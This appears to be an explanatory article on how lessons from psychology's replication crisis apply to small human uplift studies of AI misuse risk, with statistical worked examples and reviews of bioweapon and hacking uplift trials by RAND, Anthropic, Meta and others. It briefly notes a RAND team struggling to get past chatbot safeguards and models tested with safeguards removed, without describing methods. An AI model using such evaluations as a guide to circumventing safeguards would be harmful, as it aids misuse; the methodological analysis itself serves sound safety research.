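# Replication crisis lessons for small-sample human studies of AI risk

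## Human studies of AI risk and psychology's replication crisis

Some of the evidence about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from experiments on people. In the most common design, researchers give one group of volunteers an AI system, leave another group with the tools everyone already had, and compare how well the two groups do at a task. Many of these experiments are small. Psychology also relied on small experiments for decades, and after 2011 psychologists began to replicate them systematically, which means repeating them with new participants. Roughly half of the published findings they retested, and more in some projects, did not appear again. Psychologists call this episode the replication crisis.

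### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task from having an AI system, compared with having only existing tools. An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures this improvement. Suppose a researcher recruits 40 people with no training in biology and asks each to write a laboratory plan for growing a harmless bacterium, which stands in for a dangerous one. The researcher randomly assigns 20 people to use a chatbot and the internet, and the other 20 to use the internet alone. Graders who do not know which group each plan came from pass 8 of the 20 plans from the chatbot group and 4 of the 20 from the internet-only group. The uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it, is 40% over 20%, or 2. Because chance alone decided who got the chatbot, the groups should on average differ in nothing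 else, so the researcher can attribute a difference too large for chance to explain to the chatbot.

A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict one, wants to know what people could do with the model that they could not do before. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that human uplift studies test this more directly than other methods. Question-and-answer benchmarks test the model without a user and predict its practical effects poorly. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, involves people but often lacks the controlled comparison needed to show what the model added. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Six were mainly about biology, and seven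 aimed at least partly to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. One interviewee complained that people conflate how well users do with an AI today and how well they would do after a few years of practice with a model already on the market. Uplift studies measure current performance, but safety decisions often depend on performance after that practice. Despite the name, some uplift studies find no improvement.

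Human studies of AI risk cover more than dangerous tasks. In persuasion experiments, participants state an opinion before and after talking with a chatbot, and researchers measure how much it changed. Researchers who study harm to users look for changes in outcomes such as loneliness or dependence among people who use chatbots heavily. Others time programmers and scientists working with and without AI, because the more AI speeds up the development of better AI, the less time everyone else has to prepare. All these researchers must choose a sample size and an analysis and decide whether to publish, and psychologists made mistakes at each of those steps.

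### The statistical terms

The result of 8 passes against 4 is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, even though one number is double the other. If the chatbot made no difference, the same 12 people would have passed whichever arm they were in, and randomly assigning the 40 volunteers to two arms would put 8 or more of those 12 in the same arm about 30% of the time. This 0.30 is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. People often misread it as the probability that the chatbot is useless. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. This limits false positives, which are findings of an effect that does not exist, to about 1 in 20 of the cases where there is no effect, provided that the researcher runs a single test and chose it beforehand.

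An effect size is the size of the difference between arms. Researchers may report it as a ratio, such as the uplift ratio, or in standard deviations, written d. One standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary. The large replication projects convert most results to a correlation, r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate. The procedure that produces a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the invented experiment, the 95% interval runs from roughly 8 percentage points worse with the chatbot to 45 points better.

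A false negative is a failure to detect a real effect, and in a study of misuse it could mean judging a dangerous model safe. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot raised the pass rate from 20% to 40%, an experiment with 20 people in each arm would reach significance only about one time in five, so a nonsignificant result would give a regulator almost no information.

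### From 2011 to the large replication projects

*Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* (Lakens, 2025) describes a loss of confidence in psychology's findings before the current replication crisis, lasting from the 1960s to the end of the 1970s. Psychologists complained then that published experiments were hard to replicate, but few published their failed replications, so no one could tell how large the problem was.

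The second crisis began in 2011, when the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition, the influence of future events on people in the present. Because Bem had used ordinary methods, many readers concluded that something was wrong with those methods. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* recounts that critics pointed to the many choices researchers can make during design and analysis, which they named "researcher degrees of freedom", and that independent teams failed to replicate Bem's results. Ritchie, in *Rebuilding After the Replication Crisis*, recalls that at about the same time the Dutch professor Diederik Stapel was found to have faked dozens of studies, and a repeat cast doubt on a famous experiment in which people who had read words about old age walked more slowly out of the laboratory. Another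 group of psychologists showed that biased but routine use of statistics could produce essentially any result they liked. Ritchie, then a doctoral student, submitted a replication to a leading journal in 2011 and learned that it did not publish replications under any circumstances.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* gave the field a count it had lacked of how often published findings replicate. The collaboration's 270 contributing authors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could get them, sent their plans to the original authors for criticism and registered those plans publicly before collecting data. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result, and only 35 of those 97 (36%) produced a significant result in the same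 direction when repeated. The average effect size fell by about half, from r = 0.403 to r = 0.197, and the original effect was larger in 82 of the 99 pairs that could be compared.

If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have succeeded. This figure assumes an average power of 92% to detect effects as large as the originals reported. Where an original exaggerated a real but modest effect, its replication had less power than calculated, and the median replication sample was not much larger than the median original sample. Some of the 62 failures could therefore be small true effects. The success rate also depends on how replication is measured. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, while 68% of the results were significant when the collaboration pooled each original with its replication. Pooling favors success,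 though, because it does not correct for exaggeration in the original estimates.

The newest and broadest count is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education and three other fields. It was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction, the usual criterion for success, for 55.1% of the claims. The rate was 49.3% when each paper was counted once, and 49.0% for the 58 psychology papers. The replications were much larger than the original studies, with a median of 545 participants or other units against 206, so low power is less likely to explain the failures than it was in 2015. Effects shrank even more, with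 the median r falling from 0.25 to 0.10. The success rate again depended on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions.

Smaller replication projects have found similar rates. In experimental economics, 61% of 18 findings replicated, according to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) reports that 56% of 25 replications succeeded, but only 28% if the effect size also had to be compatible with the original. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025) tested 35 hypotheses in each country and confirmed 56% in the United States, 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. Most of the original studies came from the United States, so the lower rates elsewhere may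 partly reflect findings that hold in one society but not in another.

### Which findings failed

In the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, the best warning sign that a result would not replicate was an original p-value just under 0.05. Of the original results with p below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 6 of 23 with p between 0.02 and 0.04 and 2 of 11 with p above 0.04. Small original effects failed more often than large ones, and surprising effects more often than expected ones. The original team's expertise and the importance of the result predicted almost nothing. Interactions, which are claims that an effect is stronger under one condition than under another, replicated 22% of the time, against 47% for simpler effects. If an uplift study finds no overall benefit but reports that the chatbot helped only the participants with some laboratory experience, that finding is an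 interaction and is fragile for the same reason.

A larger original sample did not predict successful replication either; the correlation was slightly negative. The likely reason is that cognitive psychologists often test the same person under every condition, which removes differences between individuals from the comparison and gives high statistical power with few participants. Half of the cognitive findings replicated, compared with a quarter of the social ones. Sample size is therefore a poor guide to a study's quality unless one also knows the design. Most uplift studies compare separate groups of people, so they need more participants to reach the same power.

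Informed readers can pick up such cues. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of human forecasters in SCORE predicted replication outcomes with 76% and 78% success at best, while three automated systems built for the programme did not predict them consistently.

### Why a failed repeat is not a refutation

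The Open Science Collaboration said it had not proved any of the effects it studied true or false. Lakens gives three possible reasons for a non-significant replication: the original was a false positive, the replication was a false negative, or the effect depends on an unidentified condition that differed between the two studies. During the first crisis, most psychologists preferred the third explanation. It is sometimes right, but researchers can use it to defend any finding, so it deserves belief only once someone has identified the condition and tested it.

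Chance alone can make an original study and its repeat hard to interpret together. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how well the common criteria perform at the sample sizes found in SCORE. With a true correlation of 0.1, the usual criterion needed a repeat of about 2,200 participants to work well, but the median repeat had 556. They then combined each original with its repeat, in some analyses correcting for the selection of significant originals. Depending on the method, the combined data ruled out "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, though the combined estimates were much closer to the repeat than to the original. Some findings that failed to replicate are probably real but much smaller than first reported. That difference in size matters for safety decisions, because a chatbot that raises success by a tenth calls for a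 different response than one that doubles it.

Changed conditions are a more plausible explanation for conflicting results in human studies of AI than in most of psychology. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A repeat today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. Chatbots go out of date faster than this kind of stimulus. Models can change in the middle of a study, users become more skilled, and the control group's ordinary tools begin to include AI, as Paskov and colleagues heard from their interviewees. A repeat two years later tests a different system on different users against a different baseline, so two conflicting results could both be correct.

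A successful replication also doesn't prove that the interpretation was right. If graders in the hypothetical experiment rewarded fluent writing, the original study and the replication would both show uplift, even though the plans might fail in the lab.

### Small samples, analytic flexibility and publication bias

Scientists have blamed the low replication rates on many things, including unreliable measurement, careless design, fraud and a career system that rewards novelty. Three causes are most relevant to human studies of AI risk. The first is small samples, which give low power and estimates that scatter widely around the true value. The second is analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among defensible analyses that can give different results. The researcher with 40 volunteers could count passed plans or average the grades, and could keep or drop the people who never opened the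 chatbot. Each added option makes it more likely that some analysis will produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The third is publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the reported outcomes were significant, which fits a long-known preference for positive results.

These causes make each other worse. If 20 teams each ran the 40-person experiment and the chatbot really raised the pass rate from 20% to 40%, about four teams would reach significance. The true gap is 20 percentage points, but with 20 people in each arm, a gap must be at least 25 points, and usually 35 or more, to be significant. If only those four teams published, every published estimate would be too high, even though the effect is real and nobody cheated.

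## What calculation shows about small samples

Researchers can predict much of this distortion before recruiting anyone. The calculations need the number of people in each arm, how much individuals vary, and an assumed size for the true effect. Researchers can usually find out the first two, but they have to guess the size of the true effect, and most disputes about these calculations are about that guess.

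### How large an effect a small study can detect

Two groups of people score somewhat differently even when they have identical tools, and smaller groups differ more. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. For two arms of n people each, the standard error of d is about √(2/n), or 0.28 with 25 people per arm. An estimate is significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly at that threshold, the estimate would fall below it half the time, so the study would have only 50% power. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, put the true effect needed for 80% power, the usual minimum in public health research, at 2.8 standard errors. With 25 people per arm, that is a d of about 0.8. Very small groups need a slightly larger effect, because the researcher must also estimate how much individuals vary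 from only a few people.

| People per arm | Smallest d detectable with 80% power | Share of people without AI who score below the average AI user | Successes needed with AI if nobody succeeds without it | True success rate with AI that gives 80% power in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 93% | 5 of 8 | 70% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 90% | 5 of 10 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 79% | 6 of 25 | 30% |
| 75 | 0.46 | 68% | 6 of 75 | 10% |

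A study with 8 people per arm can reliably detect only effects nearly twice as large as d = 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size. Still, 10 people per arm may be enough for some studies of AI, since a chatbot that supplies a nearly finished answer could change performance far more than the subtle manipulations that social psychologists often study.

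The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* points out that a study has a different level of power for each effect size of interest, but critics often call a study "underpowered" as if it had only one. With 25 people per arm, power is about 11% for d = 0.2, 41% for d = 0.5 and 79% for d = 0.8. Critics make a useful point when they name the effect that the study would probably have missed and give a reason to expect an effect of that size.

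Pass-or-fail outcomes are weaker still when success is rare. Suppose nobody can do a task without AI, which is the clearest possible contrast. With 10 people per arm, 4 successes with AI and none without give a p-value of 0.09, so a significant result requires at least 5. If a few people can do the task without AI, the AI arm must have even more successes.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers plan uplift studies around the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift, and aim for 95% power. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 50% then takes about 30 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 225. Both are fivefold uplifts, but the gap between the arms shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8. The standard error of a success rate p among n people, √(p × (1 − p)/n), also shrinks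 when success is rare, but much more slowly than the gap does.

Researchers also lose information when they turn a graded score into a pass or a fail. For a small effect on normally distributed scores, a pass mark that half the participants reach reduces power as much as losing 36% of the participants, and one that only 5% reach reduces it as much as losing almost four-fifths. A safety decision may still depend on whether people complete the task, so researchers have good reason to record both the score and whether each participant passed.

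Gelman and Carlin criticise two habits in choosing the assumed effect size for a power calculation: copying the estimate from an earlier study, which is often too high, and using the smallest effect that would be important, which may be larger than the real one. FORRT's *Preregistration and Registered (Replication) Reports*, part of a guide to replication, also warns researchers never to take the effect size from a small pilot study. The second habit is easier to defend in safety work. If the smallest effect of concern, meaning the least uplift that would change a safety decision, is d = 0.5, a developer loses little by missing d = 0.1. But Gelman and Carlin's warning still applies when the result is used to estimate the uplift, because having the power to detect an effect of concern doesn't mean the true effect is that large.

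### How often a significant finding is true

The 0.05 threshold limits false positives, but the probability that a significant finding is true also depends on the study's power and on how plausible the effect was before anyone tested it.

Imagine 400 experiments, each on a different task. AI really helps with 100 of the tasks and makes no difference to the other 300, so the prior, the probability that an effect is real before the study, is 0.25. If the experiments have 80% power, 80 of the 100 real effects reach significance. With the significance threshold, written α, at 0.05, so do 15 of the 300 effects that do not exist. That makes 95 significant findings, of which 80, or 84%, are true. Now give every experiment 20% power, about the same as the invented experiment with 40 volunteers. Only 20 real effects reach significance, alongside the same 15 false positives, and the share of true findings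 falls to 57%. In general:

probability that a significant finding is true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + α × (1 − prior))

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this reasoning famous in medicine. Button and colleagues applied it to neuroscience in 2013 and estimated that the median power of studies there was 21%, so 20% is not an extreme case. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a shorter version, in which the odds after a significant result equal the odds before the study multiplied by power divided by α. A prior of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3, which a significant result multiplies by 16 at 80% power and by 4 at 20% power.

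Ioannidis added a term for bias, which he defined as the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as findings. If that proportion is one in ten, the 300 useless applications in the example yield about 44 false findings instead of 15. The table shows how the probability that a finding is true changes with the prior, power and bias.

| Prior | 80% power | 20% power | 80% power, with bias | 20% power, with bias |
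|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 31% | 39% | 18% |
| 25% | 84% | 57% | 65% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% | 85% | 66% |

With a prior of 25%, a well-powered study with this much bias is only modestly more credible than an unbiased study with 20% power, because recruiting more people does not remove bias from the analysis.

The main objection to Ioannidis's argument is that the prior has at least as much influence as power, and nobody can measure it. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called his proof partly circular because the only kinds of study whose findings came out at least 50% likely to be true were those to which he had assigned a prior of at least 50%. Applying the formula to AI would raise the same problem. A researcher who thinks that chatbots help with most tasks will start from 50% or more and trust a small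 positive study, while one who expects a search engine to be just as good will start from 10% and doubt it. The formula cannot settle their disagreement, though both should trust the finding less if the study had low power.

Goodman and Greenland also objected that Ioannidis gave every significant result the same weight, whether its p-value was 0.04 or 0.001. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. If only results with p below 0.001 counted, few of the experiments with 20% power and a prior of 25% would produce one, but about 83% of those results would be true, nearly the same as for studies with 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold. This fits the Open Science Collaboration's observation that findings with very small p-values were more likely to replicate.

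Lengersdorff and Lamm (2025), in *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?*, object to dismissing a significant finding only because the study had low power. Significance tests belong to frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a long-run frequency. On that view, a chatbot either helps or does not, and the prior in the formula has no meaning. Bayesian statistics allows such priors, but under it a significant result from a low-powered study is still some evidence of a real effect. In the example above, it raises the probability of a real effect from 25% to 57%. Lengersdorff and Lamm suspect that critics who complain of low power often really suspect selective reporting, and would prefer critics to say so.

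The formula also assumes that every effect is either real or nonexistent. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes this feature of Ioannidis's model. An AI system rarely has exactly zero effect on a task. For most safety decisions, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists, and small studies estimate size poorly.

### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

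Suppose the true uplift is d = 0.3 and many teams each test it with 25 people per arm. Their estimates will average about 0.3, but an estimate in the right direction must be at least 0.57 to reach significance, which is nearly double the true effect. The significant estimates average about 0.7. Gelman and Carlin call the average significant estimate divided by the true effect the exaggeration ratio, which here is about 2.4. They call a significant estimate in the wrong direction a sign error.

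| True d, with 25 people per arm | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.7 | 7 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.7 | 2.4 | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.8 | 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.9 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

A reader who sees only a significant estimate of 0.7 can barely tell whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.5. Sign errors are a smaller worry because they become common only when power falls below about 10%. In an uplift study, a sign error would mean concluding that a chatbot hinders people when it slightly helps them.

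Gelman and Carlin applied the method to a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polling showed that few voters change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption, the study had 6% power, significant results would exaggerate the effect almost tenfold, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect and the noise. Their other example had 2,972 respondents and was still far too small, because it concerned differences in the sex ratio of babies that were probably below one percentage point.

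These figures depend on the assumed true effect, and a sceptic can make any finding look exaggerated by assuming a tiny one. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues (2026) prefer to report either the smallest estimate that could have reached significance (0.57 in the example), which requires no guess about the true effect, or an estimate corrected for selection. Gelman, in a reply published with Lakens's (2025) *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, still recommended calculating exaggeration and sign errors, though he seldom does so in his own work because he seldom selects results by significance. Both sides agree that selection inflates estimates. Reporting every result, whatever its p-value, removes this source of exaggeration, although each small study remains imprecise.

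### What a null result rules out

Suppose 10 people try a dangerous task with AI and all of them fail. If each had a true chance p of succeeding, the probability of 10 failures is (1 − p)^10. That is 35% for a true success rate of 10%, 11% for a rate of 20%, and 5% for a rate of about 26%. So 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that the result does not rule out at the usual standard. For n people with no successes, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and 3/n is a good approximation for larger groups. The bound is 11% for 25 people and 4% for 75. Getting it below 1% takes 299 people without a single success.

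The uplift ratio is also unreliable when nobody in a small control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite when people cannot do the task at all without AI, and they consider this a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but 10 failures cannot establish that. If one person out of 10 succeeds with AI and nobody out of 10 succeeds without it, the observed ratio is infinite, but even if AI had no effect, a single success would be equally likely to occur in either group.

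Researchers often read a nonsignificant difference as no difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly all of which based the conclusion on a nonsignificant result. *Beyond "non-significant" results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases.

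Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect of concern. Suppose graders score laboratory plans from 0 to 100, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a safety team decides that an uplift of 10 points would change its decision. The test then assumes that the uplift is at least 10 points, instead of the usual assumption of no uplift, and measures how surprising the data would be under that assumption. Say the AI arm scores 2 points higher on average. With 25 people per arm, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the result is 8 points, or 1.4 standard errors, below the 10-point threshold. The p-value is 0.08, and the researcher cannot rule out an uplift of concern. With 75 people per arm, the standard error is 3.3 points, so the same result is 2.4 standard errors below the threshold and the p-value is 0.008. The researcher can now conclude that the uplift is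 probably below 10 points. Both results would be nonsignificant in an ordinary significance test.

The full procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a limit above zero and one against a limit below it, and researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant. A misuse study usually needs only the upper test, because a chatbot that makes attackers less effective poses no danger of this kind. A result can also be significantly above zero and significantly below the smallest effect of concern, which means the AI helps, but too little to change the decision.

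Ruling out an effect takes many participants. According to Lakens, if the true effect is zero, two-sided equivalence tests with 80% power need 70 people per arm to rule out effects of d = 0.5 or larger in either direction, and 191 for d = 0.3. Testing only whether the AI's benefit is below d = 0.5 takes about 50 people per arm. If the AI's true benefit is d = 0.2, that test needs about 140 per arm, because the true effect is closer to the limit.

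The conclusion depends on how well the limit is chosen. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers set the smallest important change in back pain at 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better. Where no such standard exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. Safety tests should instead base the limit on an analysis of the threat, because Lakens's rule would give the smallest studies the widest limits. With 10 people per arm, a developer could rule out only effects larger than a full standard deviation and still announce that the model had passed.

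### More power without more people

Testing each person under both conditions, as cognitive psychologists often do, can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. To detect d = 0.5 with 80% power, a study with separate arms needs 128 people in total. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, a study in which everyone works both with and without AI needs about 34. However, someone who has had a chatbot explain a procedure will still know it when trying without one, so the researcher needs to use different tasks of equal difficulty and randomize the order. Even then, some knowledge may carry over.

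Matching avoids this problem. The researcher pairs people with similar experience and randomly gives AI to one member of each pair. If the scores within pairs correlate at 0.5, 25 pairs give about as much precision as 50 people per arm without matching, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.8 to about 0.6. Adjusting for a skill test taken before the experiment has a similar effect, halving the number of people needed if the test correlates at 0.7 with the final score.

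Noisy grading hides real differences, so better measurement reduces the number of participants needed. That number is inversely proportional to the reliability of the score, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 has the same effect as adding 60% more participants. Giving each person several tasks also reduces noise, but with diminishing returns. If scores on different tasks correlate at 0.5, giving each person four tasks has the same effect as adding 60% more participants, and no number of tasks can do more than double the effective number of participants. The 100 attempts made by 10 people doing 10 tasks each therefore provide about as much information as 18 people doing one task each. For the same reason, 100 failures by 10 people do not justify the 3% upper bound on the success rate that failures by 100 different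 people would give.

In *Here are some ways of making your study replicable*, Gelman puts better measurement ahead of larger samples. He also recommends a stronger treatment and a focus on the people and situations where the effect is likely to be largest. In an uplift study, that could mean training participants to use the model well and choosing people with enough background to follow its advice. Such a study would have more power and come closer to the worst case, but its estimate would not apply to ordinary users.

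## Controlled trials of AI-assisted misuse

Several groups have run uplift studies on tasks related to weapons or hacking. RAND, an American policy research institute, ran one of the earliest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices tasks done entirely on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Developers also test their own models.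 Five of the nine results that Vaccaro and colleagues list come from Anthropic, which published more in April 2026 in the system card, or test report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI in 2024 and Amazon in 2026 ran trials whose findings depend on how the data are analyzed.

Some of these trials report an odds ratio, which is the odds of success (successes per failure) with AI divided by the odds without it. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the uplift ratio. The last column of the table gives the smallest true effect each trial could reliably detect, estimated from sample sizes or published intervals.

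| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 8 teams with AI, 4 without | Written attack plan | 0.22 points lower with AI on a 9-point scale, p = 0.64 | About 1.4 points (80% power) |
| Meta, 2024 | 62 volunteers, each in both conditions | Hacking challenge | No significant difference | d of about 0.36 (80% power), if scores correlate at 0.5 |
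| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written acquisition plan | Uplift ratios from 1.5 to 2.5 | d of 1.3 to 1.5 (80% power) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 with AI, 5 without | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt | A rise from 20% to 100% (74% power) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people in both conditions, 47 in one | Biology questions and coding | About 17% correct against 5% | Odds ratio of about 2 (80% power) |
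| Hong and colleagues | 77 with AI, 76 without | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks | Odds ratio of 3 (73% power) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 12 with AI, 6 without | Written laboratory protocol | Significantly better protocols with AI | d of about 1.5 (80% power) |

### Written plans

In RAND's study, teams of three played malicious groups and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to plan an attack. Twelve main teams covered four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. Both chatbots were versions from summer 2023. Eight specialists scored every plan for feasibility from 1 to 9. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points above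 the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points below them.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the chatbots of the time could help with, but their sample supports a narrower conclusion. The main comparison involved 36 people, but each team produced one plan, so it compared eight plans with four. Using eight graders made each score more reliable but did not add any teams. The reported difference and p-value imply a standard error of about half a point and a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. A large gain in the average plan is therefore unlikely, but the trial would have missed a true gain of one point about half the time. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful and recommended using more teams in future.

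Vaccaro and colleagues convert the result to an uplift ratio of 0.94, which implies that internet-only plans averaged a little under 4 points. The maximum score was 9, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 2.5. The trial therefore could not have found a fivefold uplift, their example of an effect worth planning for, however much the chatbots helped. When a score has a maximum, researchers need to state the smallest effect of concern in points rather than as a ratio.

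RAND also ran three extra teams with unusual backgrounds and gave all of them AI. In a critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) highlighted one whose members knew chatbots well but had no background in biology or operations. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding main teams. According to Walsh, the researchers added this team partway through, after seeing others struggle to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Mouton and colleagues inferred that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had AI. That may be right, but no team of similar people worked without AI, so the high score could reflect their skill with chatbots, their general ability or luck.

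Anthropic's trials in 2025 tested individuals instead of teams. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which participants in two groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Only the ratio for Opus 4 was statistically significant, though an earlier trial of Sonnet 3.7 had produced a significant ratio of 2.1.

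The same model seemed to double performance in one trial and had no clear effect in another. Different participants or grading might explain this, but results from groups this small would often differ this much by chance. If the standard deviation of scores is half the internet-only average, groups of 8 to 10 give 80% power to detect only ratios of about 1.7 or more. A significant ratio for Opus 4 and a non-significant one for Sonnet 4 also don't show that Opus 4 helps more, which would require a direct comparison between the two AI groups.

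According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The statistically significant ratio of 2.5 was a reasonable basis for that precaution, even if the true ratio was smaller, but the nonsignificant ratio of 1.7 would have been a poor reason to call Sonnet 4 safe.

The trials in the Mythos Preview system card used biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical errors in the AI group would count as notable. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the best of them made 2. Because none of the 12 got below 1.8, the trial is enough to show that the average was well above that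 threshold, but by the zero-success formula, up to 22% of similar biologists might still get below it. An attack needs only one capable user, and a threshold for the group average can miss that user.

Comparisons between models in that trial are less reliable. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, more than the 5.6 averaged by ten people who had used the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which might have helped, and groups of ten could easily differ this much by chance.

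In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have counted even a single plan as notable if graders judged it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. If 5% of such users could produce a qualifying plan, a group of ten would include at least one such user only 40% of the time. Anthropic describes no internet-only group in this trial, so the graders had to judge the model's contribution without seeing what similar people could do without it.

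### Tasks at a computer

Meta's hacking trial had more power than most because the same 62 volunteers, recruited inside the company, worked both with and without AI. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, this design can detect an effect that would take about 120 people per arm to detect if each person worked in only one condition. Vaccaro and colleagues list the difference in completion as not significant but give no figures. Outside readers therefore cannot run an equivalence test or use one of the more sensitive early trials to set an upper limit on uplift. If everyone used AI in the second stage, any improvement from practice would also count as uplift.

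Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They used eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without it. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

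Testing ten participants in both conditions gives more statistical power than splitting them into two groups, but AI may help some people much more than others, and ten people are too few to measure that variation well. Most of those doing the written tasks were paid staff, and some participants had experience evaluating language models. Participants also knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the questions online, and the conditions alternated in a fixed pattern rather than a random one. None of these last three weaknesses is likely to have produced an effect this large on seven of the eight problem sets.

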